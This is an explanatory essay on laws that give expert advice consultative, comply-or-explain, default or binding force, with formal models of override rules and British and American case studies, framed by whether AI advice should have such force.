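# Institutions that give expert advice binding or default force, and whether AI advice should have it

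## What it means for expert advice to have legal force

Governments take expert advice on almost everything they do, but the law usually lets them ignore it. A few laws give the advice legal force. In the US rounds of military base closures between 1991 and 2005, an independent commission finalized a list of bases to close, and the president sent it to Congress. The closures then went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days (Congressional Research Service, *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, 2019), so no member had to vote for them.

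Advice has legal force when a law attaches a consequence to it, so that a leader who dislikes it must, for instance, answer it in public or find the votes to block it. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that AI systems may soon give better advice than human experts. Leaders may still ignore that advice, as they often ignore human advice, which raises the question of whether AI advice should have legal force.

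### Degrees of force

From the weakest to the strongest, a law can give advice these degrees of force:

1. *Advice only.* The leader may follow the advice or not, and owes nobody a reply. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* restricts federal advisory committees to "solely" advisory functions, unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, and reserves the decision for the president or a federal officer.
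2. *Duty to consult.* The leader must ask named experts before deciding, but need not follow them. A British home secretary has to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before changing which drugs the law controls, and may then do the opposite of what the council recommends.
3. *Comply or explain.* The leader must follow the advice or publish reasons for departing from it. Under the U.S. Code, a president who receives a public report from a presidential advisory committee has a year to tell Congress what the administration will do about it, or why it will do nothing.
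4. *Default force.* The advice takes effect, or counts as right, unless someone with the power to do so acts against it. The list of base closures had this force.
5. *Binding force.* The leader must carry out the advice and has no lawful way to refuse it short of changing the law. Four boundary commissions recommend the map of constituencies for the House of Commons, and the minister must submit an order that puts their recommendations into effect, as Erskine May, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, sets out.
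6. *Delegation.* A law moves the decision itself from elected leaders to an expert body, so that there is no longer any advice to accept or refuse. Independent central banks set interest rates on this footing.

Advice on British constituency boundaries has moved up this scale. Until 2020 the minister had to lay the boundary commissions' recommendations before Parliament as a draft order, and both Houses had to approve it. A review finished in September 2018, which would have cut the Commons from 650 seats to 600, never took effect. The Parliamentary Constituencies Act 2020 kept the 650 seats and gave the government at most four months to lay the order after a review. It also removed the parliamentary debates from the process, as the Boundary Commission for England noted when the Act passed. The general election of July 2024 was the first on a map made under the new rule. But the same Act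 also cancelled the government's existing duty to act on the 2018 review, and changing the law in this way is the only means of avoiding binding advice.

The order of the six degrees is rough. A default that a leader can cancel with a signature may constrain her less than a duty to give reasons that a court will check. How strongly advice binds depends largely on the *override rule*, which settles who can set the advice aside, by what vote, by when and with what explanation. It also depends on the *fallback*, which is what happens if nobody acts or a proposal fails. Political scientists call this the reversion point. If an ordinary bill to close a military base dies in Congress, the base stays open, but under the 45-day rule, the base closes if Congress does nothing.

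Delegation also comes in weak and strong versions. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) describes an expert body's freedom as a "zone of discretion", the sum of the powers that politicians have given it minus the sum of the instruments they have kept for shaping or annulling what it does. Nobody can calculate this difference in numbers, but the definition helps identify bodies that have less freedom than their formal powers suggest. A central bank may have complete legal control of interest rates but very little freedom in practice if the president can dismiss its governor over any decision he dislikes. Many legislatures therefore add *for-cause removal*, which allows the government to dismiss an official only for stated misconduct or neglect, not for disagreement.

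### Why leaders tie their own hands

Because legislatures give up power like this voluntarily, Thatcher and Stone Sweet reason that the politicians must expect to gain more than they lose. Political scientists have offered several accounts of what the gain might be, and four matter most for expert advice.

Politicians may want protection from their own later temptations. A government can sincerely promise low inflation and still want cheap credit in the months before an election. If businesses and unions expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, the promise does little good even while the government is keeping it. Handing interest rates to an independent central bank makes the promise easier to believe and also binds the next government. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, treats the problem as one of fair judgment. Nobody should be judge in their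 own cause, and politicians who need to win re-election have a personal interest in how interest rates are set and how the boundaries of their own seats are drawn. Protection from temptation requires devices that are hard to override, since politicians could otherwise override them when tempted. Thatcher and Stone Sweet accordingly expect that the more politicians want to commit themselves to an outcome, the more power they will hand over and the weaker the controls they will keep.

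Other decisions fail because a policy helps many people slightly but hurts a small number badly, and the losers have a stronger incentive and a better opportunity to organise. Pettit, who takes this point from the economist Mancur Olson, mentions the siting of roads, prisons and airports. Surplus military bases present the same problem. Closing one saves each taxpayer very little but may leave a town without its main employer, and the town has a representative in Congress. After a wave of closures in the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed a law in 1977 that required long studies before any major closure, and opponents could challenge those studies in court. The Congressional Research Service reports that the law effectively ended the Defense Department's ability to close domestic bases of significant size. Members of Congress could all have wanted to spend less on bases while each fought to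 keep the one at home. If a list of closures takes effect by default, they can have the savings without voting against their own towns.

This second reason favours taking the decision away from whoever lobbies best. There are several ways to do that, so it is less clear that the reason favours experts in particular. For such disputes, Pettit himself suggests a deliberative opinion poll, in which a random sample of perhaps three hundred citizens learns the facts and discusses them together before giving an opinion.

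Another argument is that legislators lack the knowledge to judge whether a drug is safe or a power grid is stable, and they cannot rewrite a statute every time the facts change. This is the most familiar argument for listening to experts, but alone it is a weak argument for giving their advice legal force, because a leader who knows the limits of her knowledge can ask for advice and follow it without a law requiring her to. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect politicians who mainly want a good range of options to keep strong controls over the body that supplies those options, which would put those politicians near the bottom of the scale. Lack of knowledge supports stronger legal force only when there is a further problem, such as a leader who is confident and wrong, or a legislature with more technical decisions than it has time to make.

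The least flattering reason legislatures give experts power is to avoid blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist R. Kent Weaver (1986) argued that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, so politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He argued that this leads them to use strategies such as passing the buck, and to give up discretion even where keeping it would offer good chances to claim credit. A legislator with this motive will want to hand over unpopular decisions whether or not experts would handle them better. So the mere fact that a legislature gave experts power over something is poor evidence that experts are good at it.

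These motives overlap, and base closures probably involved all four. They also leave much unexplained. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out that each of these problems has many possible solutions, and that a country's history and existing institutions shape which ones its politicians consider. Some forms of organisation also spread between countries because they have become the accepted model.

### Knowledge and the right to rule

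The best-known democratic objection to giving experts power applies even if the experts are right. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones they are. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority, by which he means the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions through commands. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows far more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so in politics expertise alone would have to supply the right to rule.

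Religion is his test case. If those who know the truth should rule, then the followers of the true religion, if there is one, should rule everyone who doubts it. Hardly anyone outside that religion would accept this. The doubters don't recognise the believers as experts, and Estlund thinks even mistaken doubt of this kind can defeat a claim to power. He holds that a justification for power must be acceptable to every point of view that isn't disqualified. Crazy or vicious views are disqualified, and he leaves open exactly what else should be. He conjectures that no division of citizens into the wiser and the less wise would meet this requirement.

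Estlund had already applied the argument to economists in a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought voters were systematically wrong about economics. Estlund argued that people with an economic education might share some trait that distorts their moral judgment. Caplan had controlled for race, class and gender in his research. Estlund replied that researchers know to check for those factors only because of past experience, and that a reasonable citizen could suspect there are others still to find. Caplan answered that majorities boss people around too. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed and added that some bosses are legitimate, but he claimed that "because I know best" cannot be what makes them so.

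On Estlund's account, decisions bind people because of the procedure that produced them. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when the jury got it wrong, because a trial has a real tendency to reach the truth. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way. He argues that democracy does better than a coin toss and is the most likely to reach good decisions of the procedures that all reasonable points of view could accept. He allows that some other procedure might be more accurate, so evidence that experts outperform legislatures doesn't refute his objection.

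The usual reply is that a legislature may delegate power that it can take back. On this view, the experts' power comes from the elected body that delegated it, and their knowledge only explains why delegating was sensible. Estlund, quoted in Landa and Pevnick (2019), complains that expert rule leaves some people "formally and permanently subjected to the rule of certain others". A body that exists under an ordinary statute has formal power over people, but that power is not permanent, because a later vote can end it.

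Pettit develops this reply in more detail. Parliament keeps what he calls "hands-off" control of an electoral commission. It stays out of individual decisions, but the commission must justify each one under guidelines that all parties have accepted. He concedes that if democracy means the people's collective will governs through their representatives, then passing power to appointed boards does compromise it. He prefers to think of democracy as a system that makes policy answerable to the reasons a public recognises as relevant. On this view, citizens act partly as editors of what government does, and an editor who leaves an article untouched still shares responsibility for it because she could have intervened. Someone who holds the collective-will view has little reason to accept this argument, and the philosophical debate goes little further.

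Whether legislatures can take the power back in practice is also a factual question. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) brings together studies of courts, central banks and regulators in Europe, Africa and Latin America, along with international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. It selects institutions that had faced severe political attack, where a reversal was most likely, but finds no widespread or lasting reduction in their formal powers, which politicians had frequently widened. Politicians who wanted to rein in a body often used controls they already had or disregarded its decisions. The United States, for example, blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body but left its formal powers unchanged.

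This could be good news for the reply, since politicians who leave a body alone may be content with it, but they may also be unable to change it. Where every member state has to agree before anyone can override a body's decision or change its powers, Thatcher and colleagues regard the body's freedom as virtually unlimited. They call such bodies "trustees" and include most of the important international courts among them. Delegating to a trustee comes close to the permanent subjection that Estlund objected to. A national agency under an ordinary statute is easier to defend because a parliamentary majority can abolish it, although a coalition government may lack that majority if one partner likes the agency as it is.

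## How defaults and override rules decide who gets their way

How far politicians can undo what experts decide or advise depends on the override rule and the fallback. Economists and political scientists have built simple models of both that can be used to quantify the differences between rules.

### Proposals that nobody can amend

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance. The same analysis applies to a legislature voting on expert advice.

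Suppose a safety standard's strictness is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The fallback is 2, the middle legislator wants 5 and the adviser wants 9. Everyone prefers the option closer to their own favourite. Equal numbers of legislators want a looser and a stricter standard than the middle legislator does, so whichever side she joins has a majority.

If the legislature can amend the advice, the result is 5 even though the adviser wants 9, because 5 beats any other number in a majority vote. If the alternative is 6, for instance, the middle legislator and everyone who wants less than she does will vote for 5.

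Now ban amendments, so that the legislature must choose between the proposal and the fallback. The fallback is 3 steps from what the middle legislator wants. She will therefore accept anything up to 3 steps away on the other side, which means anything up to 8. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter who is indifferent votes yes.) If the adviser asked for 9, she would vote no and the policy would stay at 2, so the adviser asks for 8 and gets it. In symbols, let *q* be the fallback, *m* the middle legislator's favourite and *a* the adviser's. When *q* is below *m*, the highest proposal that can pass is 2*m* − *q*, and the result is

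min(*a*, 2*m* − *q*) = min(9, 10 − 2) = 8.

A worse fallback therefore helps the adviser. With a fallback of 4 the adviser gets only 6, but with a fallback of 1 it gets the 9 it wants. With a fallback of 0 even 10 would pass, though this adviser would still propose 9. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although the best size for the new bridge may not depend on the old one. School districts in Oregon could raise a certain sum without a vote. The sum depended on what the district had spent in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. Other things equal, Romer and Rosenthal expected those districts to spend more on schools, because their voters had to choose between the board's budget and almost nothing.

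They also warned about a proposal then before Congress to require federal programs to be reauthorized at least every five years, which supporters wanted as a way to remove wasteful programs. If funding ends without reauthorization, an agency can present its own budget as the only alternative to losing a program that Congress wants to keep. A harsh fallback meant to limit experts' power may therefore increase it.

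### Advice that stands unless someone blocks it

Default force means the adviser doesn't have to win a vote, but in this model that alone doesn't change the outcome. If a simple majority can restore the fallback of 2, it will do so whenever the adviser asks for 9, so the adviser will ask for 8, as before. Real legislators may prefer inaction because it attracts less blame, but the model leaves out blame. The adviser gains once blocking the advice takes more than a simple majority. In the United States, a law that blocks advice usually needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

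Treat Congress as a single chamber, and suppose that the president wants 7. Line the legislators up from the one who wants least to the one who wants most. The legislator two-thirds of the way along wants 6, and an override cannot succeed without her. The adviser recommends 9, and the following happens:

1. A majority passes a law to restore the fallback. The middle legislator is 4 steps from 9 but only 3 from 2.
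2. The president vetoes the law, being 2 steps from 9 and 5 from 2.
3. The override fails. The legislator at 6 is 3 steps from 9 and 4 from 2, so she and everyone who wants more than she does vote to uphold the veto.

The adviser gets 9. If *p* is the president's favourite outcome, *v* is that of the legislator who decides the override, and *q* is the fallback, both will protect any advice up to the lower of 2*p* − *q* and 2*v* − *q*. These limits are 12 and 10, so the adviser could have had the top of the scale. A majority of legislators would have preferred the fallback. This could not happen when the proposal needed their approval, because they would have voted no.

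The result of 9 also depends on what the blocking law may contain. If Congress can replace the advice with any policy, a majority will respond to 9 with a law that sets the policy at 5. The legislator at 6 prefers 5 to 9, so Congress has the votes to override a veto. The adviser then does best to recommend 6, because the president would veto anything lower and the legislator at 6 would not vote to override. A recommendation of 6.5 would let the majority pull the policy down to 5.5. So it matters a great deal whether legislators can only reject advice whole, as with the base closure lists. Even then, Congress can later pass an ordinary law with a different policy, so the rule protects advice only to the extent that ordinary laws are hard to pass.

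### When the adviser knows more

Everyone in this voting example knows what each policy would do, so the legislators learn nothing from the adviser, and giving the adviser more power only moves policy away from what the majority wants. The case for expert power depends on experts knowing things that leaders don't. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a better-informed expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a slightly different outcome. Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000) works through the arithmetic of a simple version.

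A leader must choose a number. The right choice is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the expert knows where it is. The leader's loss is the square of her error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. When the right choice is *x*, the expert wants *x* + *b*, where *b* is the expert's bias.

If the leader decides alone, she does best to choose 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the law makes her follow the expert, every decision is too high by *b* and her loss is *b*². With a bias of 0.2, the loss is 0.04, about half her average loss from deciding alone.

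She could also hear the expert and then decide freely. The difficulty is that the expert will not tell her the exact truth. If she believed every report, an expert who knew that the right choice was 0.5 would report 0.7. If she learned to subtract 0.2, the expert would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that only vague reports survive this, in which the expert reveals a range that contains the right choice. With a bias of 0.2, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "below 0.1" and "above 0.1". The leader responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.05 or 0.55. At the boundary, where the right choice is exactly 0.1, the expert wants 0.3, which lies equally far from both responses. Below the boundary the expert prefers 0.05 and above it 0.55, so there is no reason to lie. Each range adds the cube of its length, divided by 12, to the leader's average cost:

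(0.1³ + 0.9³) / 12 ≈ 0.061.

With *N* messages, the leader's average loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, where *b* is the size of the bias and *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The table gives this loss for several values of *b*.

| Bias | Must follow the expert | Must follow, up to a cap | Free to ignore the advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
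| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Once the expert's bias reaches 0.25, free advice conveys nothing. Between 0.25 and about 0.289, the leader would learn nothing from asking the expert but would still do better to hand over the decision than to decide alone. Above that range, deciding alone is better, and at a bias of 0.4, following the expert is the worst choice.

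This strengthens the argument from lack of knowledge. In the model, even a leader who knows her limits cannot simply choose to follow the advice. Once she has an honest report, she will want to correct it for the expert's bias, and the expert foresees this and becomes vague. If a law takes away her power to correct the report, the expert can safely be precise.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached the same conclusion under more general assumptions: the leader should delegate if the conflict of interest is small compared with her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, disputes this with a model in which a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the expert drop poor proposals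 that would otherwise go ahead, and if such proposals are common enough. Whether a veto helps therefore depends on how often an unchecked expert would push through a bad proposal, which will differ by field.

Another safeguard is a cap, where the leader lets the expert choose freely up to a limit. In this example the best limit is 1 − *b*, so an expert with a bias of 0.4 may choose anything up to 0.6. The leader's average loss is then 0.075, which is lower than if she decided alone. But she has to know the bias to set the right limit.

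### Who does the work of finding out

The expert in the voting example already knows the answer, but real experts have to spend time and money to learn it, and they may not bother if they expect others to rewrite their advice. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) used this to explain why a simple majority of the US House of Representatives would agree to vote on a committee's bill without amendments, as it could from the 1880s. By the logic of the example, that majority was accepting a policy of 8 when it could have had 5.

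In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a committee can pay to find out exactly what a policy will do. If the full House can amend the bill, it will discount proposals from a committee with different aims. The committee can then expect little influence from its expertise, so it often does not acquire any. A ban on amendments gives the committee more influence and so a better reason to investigate. The House gets a policy closer to what the committee wants, but one based on better information. Gilligan and Krehbiel find that the House benefits from the ban unless the two sides' aims are very far apart or expertise is very expensive. The House could also encourage expertise while keeping its power to amend, either by appointing committee members closer to its own views or by making research cheaper.

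The House's promise not to amend a committee's bill has to be credible, because the House will want to amend it once the committee has done the work. Gilligan and Krehbiel point out that the House made this promise more credible by giving procedural powers to the Speaker, the Rules Committee and party leaders.

An adviser can also have great influence without any such promise. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, the leader and the adviser each investigate a set of possible projects, and each may or may not learn which is best. The leader picks her own favourite if she is informed. If only the adviser is informed, she approves his suggestion as long as she expects it to be better than doing nothing. If the leader becomes informed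 in 20% of cases and the adviser in 90%, the adviser's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, even though the leader has the right to make every decision.

The scale from advice only to delegation ranks arrangements by formal authority, and the order may be different for real authority. Aghion and Tirole expect advisers to have more real authority when the leader is overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before anyone can intervene. A short deadline for overriding advice would also increase advisers' real authority, since it leaves less time to find out whether the advice is bad.

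A leader who investigates more keeps more control, but her adviser becomes more likely to be overruled and so has less reason to study the question further. If their aims differ enough, the adviser also has a reason to withhold information, because an informed leader would choose something else. Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise that they call "contingent delegation", in which the adviser can act without approval and the leader can reverse the decision, but only with great difficulty. She will reverse it only when the stakes outweigh that difficulty. Requiring a two-thirds vote similarly makes overriding the adviser hard but not impossible.

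### Unknown bias, error and legitimacy

The case for making the leader follow a mildly biased expert depends on her knowing which way the expert leans. Ottaviani also considers an expert who is equally likely to want a decision that is too high or too low by *b*. The leader then has no reason to adjust a report in the middle of the range, and the expert has no reason to exaggerate. She can follow reports between *b* and 1 − *b* and pull more extreme ones back to those limits. With a bias of 0.2 in an unknown direction, her expected loss is 0.029 if she is free to depart from the advice and 0.04 if she must follow it. The duty to follow is also worse for smaller biases. Legislatures often do not know which way a body of experts leans, and they may know even less about an AI model's leanings.

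Experts also make mistakes. In another of Ottaviani's variations, the expert sees the truth with probability *t* and otherwise sees a random number, without knowing which. If the expert allows for this by staying closer to the middle and the leader has to follow the advice, her expected loss is (1 − *t*²)/12 + *b*². With a bias *b* of 0.2, the expert must see the truth at least 69% of the time for this to beat deciding alone. At 70%, her expected loss is 0.0825, slightly below the 0.083 without advice. If an equally accurate expert treated every signal as certain, it would be 0.09, so overconfidence alone can make following an expert worse than deciding alone.

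The models also leave out legitimacy. A policy's value to each person depends only on its distance from what that person wants, so a policy of 5 has the same value whether legislators voted for it or an expert imposed it. Estlund's objection is about that difference, so changing *b* or *t* doesn't address it.

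## Duties to consult experts and to explain departures from their advice

The duty to consult and the duty to comply or explain are the two weakest legal devices. Both leave the decision with the leader. She can reject the advice without anyone's permission, so any force these duties have must come from the courts, publicity or the experts' standing.

### What a duty to consult requires

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs to keep drug problems under review. The Act sorts controlled drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for class A. To add a drug or move one between classes, the home secretary must consult the council or have its recommendation, then get both Houses of Parliament to approve a draft order. The Act does not require the home secretary to publish reasons if the council disagrees.

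A court can set aside a minister's decision if the minister skips a required consultation. In the *Aylesbury Mushrooms* case (1972), the law required a minister to consult employers' organisations before setting up a training board for their industry. His department posted a letter to the Mushroom Growers' Association, which never received it. The judge held that posting the letter was only an attempt to consult, so the order setting up the board did not bind the association's members.

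The standards for a proper consultation come mostly from *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. The minister must consult while the proposal can still change, give those consulted enough information and time to reply usefully, and consider the reply conscientiously. Judges do not ask whether the advice was right or whether the minister should have followed it.

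A claimant who proves a failure to consult may still not get the decision overturned. In 1984 the social services secretary gave local authorities' associations only days to comment on changes to housing benefit regulations. The High Court ruled that he had not consulted them properly, but it left the regulations in force. Since 2015, judges in England and Wales must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway, which helps ministers who would have rejected the advice whatever it said.

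### Cannabis and the dismissal of David Nutt

In 2002 the drugs council advised moving cannabis from class B to class C, and the government did so in January 2004. Ministers asked again in 2005 and accepted the council's advice to leave it there. In 2007 Gordon Brown's government asked a third time, amid worries about stronger strains and mental illness. The council considered these and in 2008 again recommended class C. Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, refused, arguing that the government should err on the side of caution while the harm was uncertain. Cannabis returned to class B in January 2009. Because Smith had consulted the council, received a full report and won the votes in Parliament, a court would have had little to correct.

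A month later the council recommended moving ecstasy from class A to class B, and Smith refused that too. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, was by then the council's chair. In a lecture published in October 2009, he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and he criticised the decision on cannabis. Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, dismissed him on the grounds that he could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt's supporters thought he had only discussed the evidence in public, as scientists do. Five other members had resigned by the middle of November. The home secretary appoints the council's members, and the Act did not protect Nutt from being dismissed without cause.

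The affair led the government to publish non-statutory principles for scientific advice in 2010. Under these principles, advisers may speak freely about their research, and ministers should explain decisions that go against the advice. Parliament amended the Act in 2011, but it removed a safeguard that required the council to include people from six named fields, such as medicine, pharmacy and chemistry.

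Ministers rejected the council's advice again when they banned khat, a leaf that people chew as a mild stimulant, in 2014 and nitrous oxide in 2023. Including cannabis and ecstasy, they have rejected its advice on whether or how strictly to control a drug at least four times since 2008. They also accepted a lot of advice in those years, including advice to ban many new synthetic drugs, so these four cases do not show how often they reject it. Ministers chose the stricter option in all four cases, and the council has had much more success in getting drugs banned than in keeping them legal.

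### Where comply or explain came from

The name comes from the regulation of companies. In 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Cambridge Judge Business School traces the committee's creation to the sudden collapse of two companies, Coloroll and Polly Peck, whose published accounts had looked healthy. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) set out a code of best practice for boards. No company had to follow it, but the stock exchange would require every listed company to state whether it did and, where it did not, to give reasons, which shareholders would judge. The committee preferred this to a statute, which it feared boards would obey in letter only.

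An American rule dating from 1972 requires presidents to respond to the public reports of their advisory committees, so the idea of making leaders answer their advisers is older than the Cadbury code. But the code gave lawmakers a familiar model that is easy to accept, because the experts get an answer and elected leaders keep the decision. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee now makes recommendations to bank regulators on these terms, and several countries apply a similar rule to forecasts from their fiscal councils.

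British courts have not demanded much of a minister's reasons. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, found that official leaflets had misled people about the safety of their pensions, and the government rejected the finding. In *Bradley* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject such a finding, but needs a better reason than preferring his own view. Ministers probably have more freedom to reject a forecast or a policy recommendation, because *Bradley* concerned findings of fact made after an investigation. American courts examine an agency's reasons far more closely.

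### The Low Pay Commission

The Low Pay Commission recommends Britain's minimum wage rates. Its nine members come from employers, trade unions and universities, and according to its report *20 years of the National Minimum Wage* (2019), all its recommendations up to then had been unanimous. The National Minimum Wage Act 1998 required ministers to consult the commission before setting the first rates. Since then, consultation has been optional. If ministers consult it on rates and then depart from its recommendations, they must lay a statement of reasons before both Houses of Parliament. If the commission misses its deadline, ministers may act as though they had not consulted it.

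Ministers usually follow the advice. The report that the Low Pay Commission (2026) published on the rates for April 2026 was its 27th, and ministers have departed from its recommendations on at least four occasions:

- In 1998 the commission recommended £3.60 an hour from the age of 21 and £3.20 for workers aged 18 to 20. Ministers accepted the £3.60 but started it at 22, and set £3.00 for younger workers. They told Parliament that they would look again at 21-year-olds if the commission later repeated its advice, as Hansard (1998) records.
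- In 2008 they again refused to extend the adult rate to younger workers, according to Eurofound's *Government accepts recommendations for increase in national minimum wage* (2008). The change came in October 2010, twelve years after the commission first proposed it.
- In 2013 the business secretary, Vince Cable, rejected a freeze in the apprentice rate and raised it by 3p. Public Finance's *Minimum fuss* (2026) gives this as an example of something that rarely happens.
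- In 2015 ministers raised the apprentice rate by 57p, when the commission had recommended 7p.

All four departures concerned young workers or apprentices. The business department (BIS) explained the last one in *Regulations implementing the National Minimum Wage* (2015). The commission had found that many employers were underpaying their apprentices, and it thought a large rise might lead them to offer fewer places. Ministers answered that better pay would attract more and better applicants, and that apprentices make firms more productive and would still cost less than other 16-year-olds. They estimated that the rise would cost employers £75.6 million.

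This is a real explanation, but it doesn't estimate how many apprenticeships might disappear. It cites a finding that adult apprenticeships return £18 for every £1 the government invests, but that finding has little bearing on whether a garage would still take on a 17-year-old at £3.30 an hour.

A month later the government made a much bigger change without rejecting any advice. The chancellor, George Osborne, announced a higher "National Living Wage" for workers aged 25 and over, with a target of 60% of median earnings by 2020. The commission's main task for adult pay then became working out which rate would meet the target. By April 2018 about 1.6 million jobs held by workers over 25 were on the minimum, whereas the apprentice decision had affected about 75,000 people.

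The commission's advice has continued to follow its instructions, which ministers loosened for 2026. The *Low Pay Commission remit 2026* (2026) makes two-thirds of median pay a "key reference point" and lets the commission decide how fast to bring the rate for 18-to-20-year-olds up to the adult rate, with priority for young people's job prospects. The economist Cominetti notes in *It's good to be flexible* (2026) that sticking to two-thirds would have meant a rise of 5.7%. The commission recommended 3.9% for both adults and young people, and the chancellor adopted it, which takes the adult rate to £13.21 in April 2027. Cominetti thinks this was sensible, and that the rigid target had produced a larger rise than intended in 2025. The Low Pay Commission's *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026) calls the choice of target political and offers evidence to help ministers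 make it.

### The Climate Change Committee

Under the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must set a legal limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period, known as a carbon budget, about twelve years ahead. They must first take the advice of the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that the Act created. If they set a different limit from the one the committee recommends, they must publish their reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government has to reply.

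Ministers set the first six budgets, which run to 2037, at the level the committee recommended, so they never had to publish reasons for choosing a different one. They came closest to refusing its advice on the fourth. In 2011 the Treasury and Vince Cable wanted a looser limit for 2023 to 2027. The prime minister, David Cameron, chose the committee's figure but promised a review in 2014. The Act allowed ministers to loosen the budget only if circumstances had changed significantly. The committee advised that they had not, and ministers kept the budget. The advice prevailed over powerful ministers, but it is hard to tell how much the prospect of explaining a refusal contributed, since Cameron also had a green reputation to protect.

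A government can agree to a limit for the 2030s without having to do much at the time. Adopting the policies to meet it is harder, and the committee has had less success with those. In June 2026 it found that the government was not cutting emissions fast enough and needed a more ambitious plan for electrification, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026).

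The Act also makes ministers report to Parliament on how they will meet the budgets, and the High Court has enforced this duty twice. In 2022 it ruled that the minister had approved the government's net zero strategy without knowing enough about what each policy would contribute. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver only 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, and the published strategy left this out. In 2024 the court found the replacement plan unlawful too. The rulings made the government redo its reasoning, but the judges could not tell it which policies to choose.

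For the seventh budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, the committee recommended emissions 87% below 1990 levels by 2040, as Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025) reported. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party wins a majority at the next election. Ward (2025) disputes her case in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. The UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie, for 2 September 2026, to bring in a repeal bill, though such motions seldom lead to a law. Scotland amended its own climate law in 2024, replacing its annual targets with carbon budgets after the committee had said that the Scottish target for 2030 was out of reach.

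### Whether explaining constrains anyone

Governments have published few formal explanations for rejecting these bodies' advice, so the best evidence on the quality of such explanations comes from companies. *A Review of Compliance with Cadbury* reports that early research found very high adherence to the code, and that Cadbury gave much of the credit to the stock exchange's disclosure rule. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) followed 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies departing from the code often gave standard explanations with little information for shareholders. A 2009 study for the European Commission found the explanations inadequate in more than 60% of the cases it examined.

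In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed the others, including those that complied. A minister may also have good reasons to reject advice, and a duty to explain is useful if it distinguishes her from a minister who has none. That requires readers who can judge the reasons and act on their judgment. Small shareholders have little reason to study an annual report. Opposition parties and journalists read ministers' reasons more eagerly, but a government with a majority rarely loses a vote over them.

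The duty probably prevents decision-makers from silently rejecting advice, which has some value. It is much harder to show that the duty changes decisions, because a high acceptance rate may mean that advisers asked only for what they could get. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the adviser who wants 9 proposes 8 because 8 will pass, and anyone who counted only the votes would think the adviser got everything they wanted. The Low Pay Commission's record since 2015 is weak evidence for a similar reason, since ministers chose the target before the commission chose the rate. The drugs council's success rate may be lower partly because it kept giving advice that ministers did not want to hear.

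The two bodies also have different supporters. A minister who rejects a unanimous recommendation from the Low Pay Commission antagonises both employers and unions, whereas a home secretary who overrules the drugs council on cannabis mostly upsets scientists. BIS's *Triennial Review of the Low Pay Commission* (2013) found that employers and unions both valued the Commission's independence, and it credited the Commission with winning broad acceptance for a controversial policy. This difference in support may explain more of the gap between the two bodies' records than the fact that only one of the two laws requires a statement of reasons.

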